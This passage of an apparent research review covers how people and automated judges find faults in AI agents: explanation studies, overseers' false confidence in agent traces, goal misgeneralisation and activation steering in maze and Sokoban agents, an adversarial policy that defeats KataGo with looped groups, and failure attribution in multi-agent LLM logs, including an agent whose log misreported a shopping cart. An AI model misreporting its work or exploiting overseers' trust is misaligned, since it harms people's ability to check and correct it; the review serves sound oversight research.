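A more serious limitation is that the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten errors by editing numbers in the displayed tree, because pilot participants rarely noticed the agent's natural errors. They left only the mismatch in the number of marines unedited, and nobody in the comparison group found it. The edited trees no longer exactly recorded what the agent had computed, so the recall figures probably overstate how well people would find its actual faults. The researchers also did not correct each error and rerun the search to see whether the move changed. As in the banelings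 example, an error in a branch that the agent rejects may have no effect on its choice.

### Two kinds of explanation, separately and together

Researchers have to vary an explanation to learn whether it helps. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* with 124 people and a simpler game, in which an agent repeatedly chose which of four objects to attack. One group saw saliency maps, another reward-decomposition bars, a third both and a fourth neither.

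The bars divide the agent's estimate of an action's value into types of reward. If Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent expects after taking action a in state s, then

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

where each term covers one type, such as damage to enemy forts or damage to friendly ones. Suppose attacking a fort has an expected gain of 120 from enemy damage and an expected loss of 30 from friendly damage, for a total of 90. Attacking a tank has a gain of 70 and a loss of 10, for a total of 60. The agent attacks the fort, and the bars reveal that it does so despite the greater expected harm to its own side. Like the search tree, the bars display numbers that the agent uses to decide.

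After 14 decisions, participants described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a rubric. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither.

The bars also exposed a fault that the agent's moves did not. Even when the agent attacked enemies, it predicted heavy penalties for harming its friends. During training it had sometimes attacked at random, and its estimates included the penalties for future accidents of this kind. The random attacks stopped after training, but the estimates stayed the same. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the bars, though most people who saw the bars missed it.

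More information could also hinder participants. They tried to predict each move before seeing its explanation. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. A person who can describe an agent's general aims may still be unable to predict its next move.

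### Choosing which behaviour to watch

In all the studies above, the researchers chose what people saw. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) instead lets people search for recordings of an agent driving a car on a motorway. A user picks conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 2 behind another car and ends in lane 4", and the tool finds matching clips. A user with a hunch about the agent can therefore look for cases that would disprove the hunch.

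The researchers made a faulty driver by combining two agents. An ordinary agent drove until a trigger occurred, such as being in a certain lane beside another car, and then an agent that tried to cause collisions took over. Thirteen people with some training in AI watched the switch happen in two videos and proposed a trigger. Eight of them then tested their ideas with the search tool, and the other five used a fixed set of 40 clips that an algorithm had picked as important.

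Six of the eight people with the search tool revised their first idea. Four of them improved their score and two scored the same. Only one person in the other group revised an idea, and that person's score fell. Three of the five abandoned the correct trigger for a vaguer answer, often complaining that they couldn't find the clips they needed.

The researchers built the fault themselves, so they could reliably check whether people had found it. But 13 people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, and a fault with a clear trigger is easier to search for than one that training has spread through a network. One person with the tool had only part of the answer but became more confident in it, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias.

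### Coding agents in 2026

More recent studies use language-model agents, whose logs can run to hundreds of lines. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), people debugging teams of agents spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading messages before they tried an edit. Some researchers work on finding faults in such logs automatically, while others have tested whether presenting the logs better helps people find faults themselves.

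In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) built a system that uses a GPT-4 model to classify a coding agent's failure, then produces a flow diagram, a written explanation and suggested fixes. Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs took part in the study. The developers identified the root cause with 89% accuracy using these reports, 68% using an explanation from a general chatbot and 42% using the raw trace. For the non-technical group, the figures were 76%, 52% and 18%.

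These differences are large, but each person judged only one failure in each format, so each percentage is based on just ten judgments. The failures also differed between formats. Joshi doesn't say who decided the correct root causes. The report names a root cause, so if the answer key used the same categories as the system, participants could score well by copying the report without diagnosing the failure themselves.

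Of the 32 failures Joshi collected, 18 were classified as "exceeded iteration limit without progress", which describes how a run ended. Joshi had deliberately limited some runs to one or two attempts, so a participant who gave this answer may have identified a setting in the harness rather than a fault in the agent's reasoning. The system's classifications matched human ones in 26 of the 32 cases, but Joshi doesn't report what participants concluded when the system was wrong.

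Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They turned ten traces from real coding sessions into diagrams with failed actions in red. Twenty people answered a multiple-choice question about each trace, using diagrams for five and ordinary logs for the other five, and the researchers swapped the formats between two groups. Accuracy was 95% with diagrams and 76% with logs, and the average time fell from 100 seconds with logs to 44 with diagrams. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and some were only about what had happened. This is good evidence that diagrams make a record easier to read, but a diagram contains no more information than the original trace about why the model chose an action.

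### Confidence without accuracy

Joshi's developers rated their confidence at 6.1 out of 7 with the structured reports and 3.2 with raw traces. Their accuracy also rose, so the extra confidence may have been justified. Such confidence is often unjustified. For example, people felt they understood ACTER's crash explanations but couldn't prevent new crashes.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found the same problem with a web-browsing agent. They redesigned its trace to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the new trace, twelve people found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In an earlier study by the same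 group, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

More checking doesn't help if people check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied widely. A wrong diagnosis can also narrow the search. Engineers in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warned that if an AI report describes something as normal, "you might not even think about looking there".

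One possible remedy is to present the case against an answer as well as the case for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using AI answers to difficult exam questions. Half the answers were wrong, and each group had 25 people. Their figures imply that people accepted about 54% of the wrong answers with no explanation, about 58% with an argument in favour, and about 47% with arguments on both sides. When people saw the model's written reasoning, they accepted more of the correct answers but almost the same share of the wrong ones, so the paper overstates its finding when it claims that reasoning traces persuade people regardless of correctness. Even with both arguments, people judged only 60% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

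## A maze agent that goes to the wrong place: reading goals and plans inside a network

People could inspect the Tug of War agent's predictions because its designers had built the search that produced them. Most trained agents have no built-in search, so researchers have to look in their activations for any goal or plan they have. The clearest attempts involve networks that play on grids, where a person can easily check a supposed goal or plan against the board.

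### Two goals that fit the same training

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse still moved through the maze competently but went to the top-right corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

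Watching the agent during training could not have revealed the problem, because "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" produce the same moves. Langosco and colleagues treat finding the goal as a problem of inference:

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) p(R)

Here R is a possible goal, τ is the path the agent took, and p(R) is how plausible the goal seemed beforehand. If two goals give every training path the same probability, the paths are not evidence for one over the other, and someone who starts out at 50–50 will still be at 50–50 after a million training mazes.

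Moving the cheese distinguishes between these two goals but doesn't rule out others. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, next to a wall. The agent later ran past coins in other places, so it might have learned to move right or to head for a tall wall. Further experiments favoured "move right". Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, though nothing in its training had rewarded colour over shape.

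More varied training helps, even if nobody knows what the agent has learned. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. The maze required more variation, because the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the maze in a simpler form, "Cheese in the Corner", for work on training methods.

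### Channels that follow the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of these agents. In its training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 area. They ran the agent in 5,239 new mazes where the cheese was outside that area and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it hadn't simply learned to go to the corner.

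The researchers then tried to predict whether the agent would go to the cheese, using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the split to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and in steps. The prediction was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close. The straight-line distance from the split seemed to have its own effect, even though it doesn't change how long the walk takes, so the agent may respond to cheese that merely looks near. The evidence for this is weak, since leaving that distance out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%.

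The network is convolutional, which means it applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Its middle layers therefore still form rough maps of the maze. A layer about halfway through has 128 of these maps, called channels, each with 16×16 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through them by eye and found eleven in which high values appeared where the cheese was and moved with it.

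To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced their contents with activations from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when the cheese was somewhere else.

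A second test gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese channels, as it should. But most of the effect remained when the cheese hadn't moved, so these channels probably also carry other information about the maze. An average over all squares can also hide a large change at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

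### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues then changed just one activation out of 32,768. They chose a square in the maze and set the matching point in channel 55, one of the cheese channels, to +5.5. In some mazes, the agent went to that square and ignored the real cheese.

The edit didn't work everywhere. To measure how well it worked, they took the shortest path to the chosen square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it:

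P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

In 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, P averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are averages per step, not success rates. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk the whole path without a wrong turn only about 1.3% of the time, though it might still arrive by a detour. The edit worked less well for squares far from the agent's usual route to the corner. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit, so the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

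They also steered the agent with whole patterns of activations. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar "top-right vector" drew the agent to the corner, while subtracting it did nothing. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector in the same run produced both effects.

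Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. They have good evidence that the cheese's position affects the agent's moves through these channels. This is weaker evidence of a goal, because a network can represent where the cheese is without aiming for it. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, and an agent that can't detect any cheese will ignore it whatever its goal is. The researchers also didn't find matching channels for the corner. A single rule, such as "head up and to the right unless cheese is near", might also fit most of the results.

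### Reading a plan from a Sokoban board

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban well without any built-in component for predicting what its moves will do. The agent's network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. The paper calls each run a tick.

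They trained linear probes to predict two things about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. Together, the predictions form a map of arrows.

They scored the probes with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For the four directions of the agent's own movement, the final-layer probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84. Probes given the square's contents instead of the activations scored 0 for three directions and 0.23 for the fourth. For a fairer comparison, they also gave both kinds of probe the eight neighbouring squares, and the scores were about 0.87 with activations and 0.33 to 0.35 without. The network had therefore computed information about the future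 that isn't obvious from the nearby squares.

The arrows changed from tick to tick, as routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor where the agent could not get behind it to push it further. A few ticks later, they showed a longer route that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it fifteen extra ticks, the decoded plan predicted its later actions better.

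To check that the agent used the plan, the researchers built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally took. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the correct first move at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
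|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random directions of the same size succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so the gap between the rows is better evidence than the success rates alone. The gap is large in most cases.

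### Failing because the plan isn't finished

Bush and colleagues also used the plan to diagnose a failure. They built 200 levels with one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto its target, it blocks the corridor and can't finish the level. The agent made this mistake and failed all 200 levels.

The decoded plans suggest why. The agent plans the route to the far box backwards from the end of the corridor, and it makes its first push before the route has reached the entrance. If this explains the failure, extra time should help, and longer corridors should need more of it. Both predictions were correct. When the agent was given time to stand still first, it solved the vast majority of the levels. In a related set of levels, the number of moves it had to spend standing still to solve at least half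 of them rose with the length of the corridor, from none for 2 squares to one for 4, two for 10 and three for 14.

The missing piece of the plan was an arrow leading the agent into the corridor. Writing that arrow into the activations also let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. This diagnosis is more useful than "the agent is short-sighted" because it suggests an easy fix.

Agents of this kind can sometimes gain extra computing time on their own. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a separately trained agent of the same design "paces" in cycles at the start of a level, which lets it do more computation before it commits to a push. The pacing would look like a fault to someone who saw only the agent's moves.

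### How the network builds the plan

Probes can show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of this from the weights. They labelled the network's 96 channels by hand and found 59 that hold parts of the plan. For example, a high value at one square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing that of a random 37 of the 59 plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

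The network builds a route in four steps, all of which run at the same time across the board:

1. Weights that read the board switch on short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and cancel it, so that another route can take over.
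4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested parts of this account by altering the network. When they forced the values at a wall to be positive, the plan went straight through the wall. When they removed the weights that let two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. They also found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they trained from different random starts.

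Their account also explained a failure. The network, trained only on 10×10 boards, failed zigzag levels larger than 15×15. In another large level that it failed, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the plan's activations fade as the path got longer, until the plan stopped growing. When they multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25. The plan still fades on much larger boards. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for one 40×40 level got stuck in a loop.

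The mechanism also shows how a goal can differ from what behaviour suggests. The agent usually takes short routes because they connect first, not because it prefers them, even though its training penalised every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not represent length. When the researchers started the network with two half-built routes, each two squares from completion, it chose the one with 13 squares over the one with 7.

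They argue that earlier probes found a representation that predicts the plan but does not cause the moves, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with it. Their results only partly support this. Editing the channels for the agent's movement produced the intended move 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. For boxes, the gap was much smaller, at 86.3% and 82.5%. They also left 21 channels unlabelled and can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. Both Sokoban and the maze suit this kind of work because the network keeps a map of the board, which a language-model agent doesn't have.

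### KataGo and groups that form a loop

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat KataGo, using less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. Amateurs can beat this second program, yet it won 72% of its games against a version of KataGo that ran ten million search steps per move, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman.

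The attacker lures KataGo into building a group of stones that forms a loop, then slowly surrounds it. In one game, KataGo could have saved the group as late as move 189 with a move that a beginner might have found. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging such groups, which are normally very rare.

That identifies the type of position but not the error in the network. To look for the error, Wang and colleagues made pairs of almost identical boards. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the loop but leaves the winner, the best next moves and the safety of every group unchanged. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. Since so little else differs, a large difference in activations is probably related to the loop.

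Two channels in layer 26, labelled M4 and K15, stood out because their activations differed across the whole board in all three pairs that compared a complete loop with a broken or unfinished one. The difference was fainter when the looped group was safe anyway. Both channels looked normal in a fourth pair, where the loop was already broken on both boards, which shows that they don't react this way to just any moved stone.

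Wang and colleagues also compared versions of KataGo from before and after its developers began training it on looped positions. The early layers barely changed, and clear differences began around layers 16 to 22. M4 and K15 differed between the versions too.

This narrows the search to the later layers and offers two channels to examine, but it doesn't locate the fault. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between versions begin before layer 26, so M4 and K15 may only pass on an earlier error. They also made no edits like those in the maze and Sokoban studies. An obvious next test would be to copy the two channels from the board with the broken loop into the run on the board with the complete one. If this corrected KataGo's judgement, the channels would at least help carry the error to its decision. We still wouldn't know what calculation the network performs on a group of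 stones or why a loop disrupts it.

Training on more examples doesn't require an answer to that question, and over six months it greatly reduced the original attacker's success. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against a version of KataGo from December 2023. The developers added more looped positions to the training data. Another attacker then used a larger, oblong loop to win 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 search steps per move.

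## Teams of language-model agents: finding the step that caused a failure

People who debug language-model agents usually start with the trace. Many of these agents work in teams, where one plans, others browse the web or write code, and they pass messages to one another. One agent's mistake can spread through several messages before anything looks wrong. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for the failure.

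### Decisive errors

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a definition that later researchers have mostly adopted or argued with. Take a failed run τ and replace the action at step t with a correct one. Keep the earlier steps, and assume that the later steps follow correctly from the change. If this corrected run τ⁽ᵗ⁾ would succeed, the original action was a decisive error. A run may contain several, so they blame the earliest:

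t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

where Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success.

Suppose a user asks a team how much a museum's adult ticket price rose between 2019 and 2024. The price went from €12 to €15, so the answer is €3. The team works as follows:

1. The planner asks the web agent for both prices.
2. The web agent opens the right page but reports €12 and €9. The second figure is the child price.
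3. A checker, whose job is to compare the figures with the page, approves them.
4. The planner passes the figures to the coding agent.
5. The coding agent subtracts and reports that the price rose by −€3.
6. The planner tells the user that the price fell by €3.

The first visibly odd result is at step 5, three steps after the cause. Correcting step 2 would fix the answer, and so would correcting step 3, because the checker would then send the figures back. Both are decisive errors, but under the definition, the cause is step 2 because it comes first. The coding agent used the figures it received correctly.

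### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed traces in a benchmark called Who&When. Of these, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled, each for a single question, and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts divided the traces among themselves and named the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, discussed those until everyone agreed, and then checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours in total. They read the traces but did not rerun them with corrections, so each label is a judgment about what a correction would do.

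Zhang and colleagues then asked a language model, mainly GPT-4o, to act as judge, with three kinds of prompt:

- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge sees one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

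Reading everything at once found the right agent most often (53.5%), while going step by step found the right step most often (14.2%). These figures are averages over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the user's question. Random guessing would find the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12% of the time. The all-at-once judge found the right step only about 9% of the time, worse than guessing. On the longest traces, all three methods scored close to zero.

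Finding the agent that caused a failure is easier than finding the step, partly because one agent may act many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

### What each agent saw

Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they received. In the museum example, such a record might show that the web agent reported €9 but not whether €15 was on the page. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, developers couldn't reliably attribute the failure from the agents' outputs alone.

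The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed traces with every agent's full input, and software for rerunning the systems. It covers two kinds of agent team and a coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. In the best method, a judge agent searches the trace, proposes suspect steps and tests them by rerunning the system from those points. When given the correct answer to the task, it identified the agent responsible for the failure in 66.7% of cases and the step responsible in 33.3%. Without it, the figures were 60.6% and 27.6%.

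Most of the improvement over earlier scores came from the fuller record. Without reruns, the same kind of judge agent found 30% of the decisive steps, but this fell to 17% when Chen and colleagues hid the inputs and the description of the system. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's traces, where the judge found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third.

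### Checking each step against rules

A judge that simply looks for a mistake must also decide what counts as one. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, first write explicit rules and look for places where the agent broke them:

1. Convert the trace to a standard format.
2. Have a language model write rules from the descriptions of the tools and from any policy the agent must follow. At each step, it adds rules based on the task and on what has happened so far.
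3. Give each rule a condition for when it applies. Check the applicable rules at every step, using code where possible and a language model otherwise.
4. Record each violation along with the evidence for it.
5. Give a judge the trace, the violations and a checklist covering nine categories of failure. The judge picks the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure, but may decide that a violation doesn't matter.

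Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes a policy rule that forbids deleting data without the user's confirmation. Other rules come from the run itself. When a shop's agent said that 11 T-shirt options were available, AgentRx counted the options in the tool's reply and found that the agent was wrong.

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improves step accuracy by an average of 75% over earlier work. A stricter comparison is with the same judge working without the added evidence. The best version of AgentRx raised accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7% on 39 failed customer-service runs, but only from 32.6% to 36.4% on 44 Magentic-One runs. On a set of cloud-maintenance runs, which typically had only three steps, accuracy was already 80.2% without the added evidence.

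The rules can also draw the judge's attention to a symptom instead of the original error. In one Magentic-One run, the planner based its plan on the false assumption that a PDF had been downloaded. The checks flagged a blocked request much later, at step 51, and the judge identified that request as the cause of the failure.

### Changing a step and running the rest

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test possible corrections. They use single agents, but the idea is the same as in Zhang and colleagues' definition:

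1. Ask a language model for three lightly edited replacements for a step.
2. Insert one replacement, keep the earlier steps and redo all the later ones.
3. Give the step a responsibility score of 1 if any of the three replacements turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise.
4. Keep the successful replacement that changes the step least.
5. Have two more model-based critics review the diagnosis.

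A similarity score measures the size of a change by comparing the tokens at matching positions in the old and new steps. If one token out of ten changes, the score is 0.9, where 1 means no change. The score can exaggerate small edits, because adding one word at the start moves every later token out of position.

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but Bonagiri and colleagues carried out real reruns on only one of their four benchmarks, which involved writing short Python programs. On the other three, which account for 354 of the repairs, a language model predicted whether the repaired run would succeed. On the programming benchmark, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures, while asking the model to revise its whole answer repaired 80.3%. CausalFlow's edits were smaller, which makes them more useful for diagnosis but not necessarily for getting a working program.

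Correcting a step can also fix the team's answer when the original mistake was made earlier. In the museum example, replacing the coding agent's calculation with one that used €15 would give the right answer, although the wrong figure came from step 2. To find the earliest decisive error, an investigator has to test the earlier steps too.

Testing 3 replacements at each of 30 steps, with 10 reruns per replacement, takes 900 reruns. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) trained a small model on past replays to predict which events are worth testing. On unfamiliar groups of traces, the model's top five suggestions included 93% of the events that replay would have ranked as most important. They stress that even the replay results depend on which changes the investigator tries.

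### Turning the trace into a graph

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, also use explicit checks, but they first reorganise the trace. Their system, AgentScope, has three stages:

1. Build a graph with one node for each step and links that show which steps depend on which. Each node summarises the step's purpose, context, reasoning and action, along with signals such as whether the agent thinks it has finished.
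2. Check the graph for ten kinds of failure, such as ignoring an instruction, repeating earlier steps or stopping too soon. A language model answers a narrow question for each check and sees only the relevant parts of the graph.
3. Keep all the suspected failures, then have a judge choose the one whose later effects best explain the bad outcome.

One of the checks is for actions that don't match the agent's reasoning. For example, an agent might write that it needs to look up a price and then call a calculator. The check compares the stated purpose with the tool, its arguments and the result the call seems meant to produce. If they don't match, AgentScope records a suspected failure at that step.

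The graph makes a diagnosis easier to inspect because a person can see which check failed and why. But language models fill in much of the graph and answer the questions about it, and they can make mistakes at either stage. The checks also compare parts of the trace with each other, so an agent that misreads a price and then acts consistently on the wrong figure would pass the check for mismatched actions.

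### Working backwards from a complaint

*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts with the user's complaint. In its example, an agent assumes at step 5 that a setting is 40 without checking the configuration. It reuses the number at step 12 and gives the user a wrong result at step 20. The user then points out that the configured value is 42.

SIRCA searches backwards for steps that share words, numbers, files or tools with the complaint. A language model labels step 5 as the origin of the error, step 12 as a step that passed it on, and step 20 as where it became visible. SIRCA links these steps in a graph and estimates how strongly each one leads to the complaint. A model then proposes repairs, and SIRCA removes the affected steps from the graph and calculates how much of the connection to the complaint disappears.

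SIRCA never reruns the agent, which makes it useful when a rerun would be impractical or impossible, but also means that its "interventions" are predictions about what a repair would do. Who&When has no user complaints, so Jiang and colleagues wrote substitutes from information about the failure. The scores on Who&When therefore don't measure how much a real complaint helps.

### Current scores and simple guesses

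Step accuracy on Who&When has risen a lot since 2025:

| | Automatically assembled teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, with the correct answer | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| SIRCA, across five models | 39.7–51.6% | 22.4–31.0% |
| AgentScope, reported range | 25.4–77.8% | 22.4–34.5% |

The settings differ, so small gaps between scores mean little, and AgentScope's 77.8% is the top of a very wide range. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists the best published scores as 52% and 28%. Newer models are not an easy solution, because Jiang and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its accuracy inside SIRCA.

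Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. *DeFA* (2026), which traces how the content of one step affects others, reports that plain step-by-step prompting found 66% to 72% of the decisive steps, depending on the model, in the text portion of Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark.

Naagarajan and Streif show how a high score can come from the position of the labels. They studied customer-service agents on a benchmark that defines success by the final state of a database. This let them find exactly when a run became impossible to rescue, which is the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required state. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a change. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, and by convention the label marks the point where it stopped.

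That point is usually at the end. On one set of 110 retail failures, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time, while Naagarajan and Streif's activation-based method was right 12% of the time. When they counted only failures with a verified decisive step, fixed guesses like this did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best guess that ignores the text. Several published methods still do well by this standard on Who&When, but the original prompts don't always. On the Magentic-One traces, the best of the three prompts scored 8.8%, while always naming the last step scores 12%.

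### Why 94.9% may be too easy

*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) has the highest score. It links the steps in a graph, works backwards from the step where an error appears, and ranks the earlier steps as possible causes. The top-ranked step was the actual cause in 94.9% of 550 cases. The method doesn't use a language model to make the diagnosis.

Wang made all 550 failures artificially. For each one, a template produced a correct trace of 8 to 15 actions, and a program then inserted one bug and carried its effects forward to a visible error. The program put 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3, 30% at steps 4 to 6 and 10% later. AgentTrace gives 70% of its weight to position, and the position features alone achieved 87.3% accuracy.

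Always guessing step 2 would score only about 30% if the early bugs were split evenly between steps 2 and 3. The position features also include the distance to the visible error, so the generator probably placed bugs and errors a predictable distance apart. AgentTrace's weights came from another 50 artificial cases, which would help it learn such a pattern. Each case also had exactly one cause and a known error step to start from.

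Wang replies that early planning mistakes do have large effects in deployed systems. TraceElephant offers some support for this. Decisive errors in Magentic-One and the coding agent were concentrated in the early steps, but those in the automatically assembled teams were spread throughout the run. AgentTrace would need to be tested on natural failures to show that its ranking carries over to them.

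GPT-4 was right in 68.5% of the cases and wrong in the other 173. Its most common mistake, made in 82 of those 173 cases, was to name the step where the error appeared rather than the step that caused it. In one example, a coding agent typed "=" instead of "==" at step 3, a reviewer approved the code, and the tests failed at step 5, which GPT-4 named as the cause.

### When there may be no single right step

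Even a perfect reader of traces could disagree with the labels. In the museum example, Zhang and colleagues' rule assigns the failure to the web agent. Chen and colleagues would assign it to the checker, because they place responsibility at the point where an agent fails to catch a mistake it was supposed to catch. Bi and colleagues look for the error with the largest later effect. Each choice could be sensible, depending on whether the developer wants to improve the web agent or the checker.

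These differences affect real labels. Barke and colleagues describe a Who&When trace in which the planner recovered from the labelled mistake by switching to another agent. The run failed only after an agent invented a file path in a later step. Before discussion, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.64 on steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

A judge may therefore score low because it applies a different definition of the decisive step. When Naagarajan and Streif told a judge to count the point where an agent simply gave up as the decisive step, the judge's accuracy on one set of airline failures rose from 41% to 85%.

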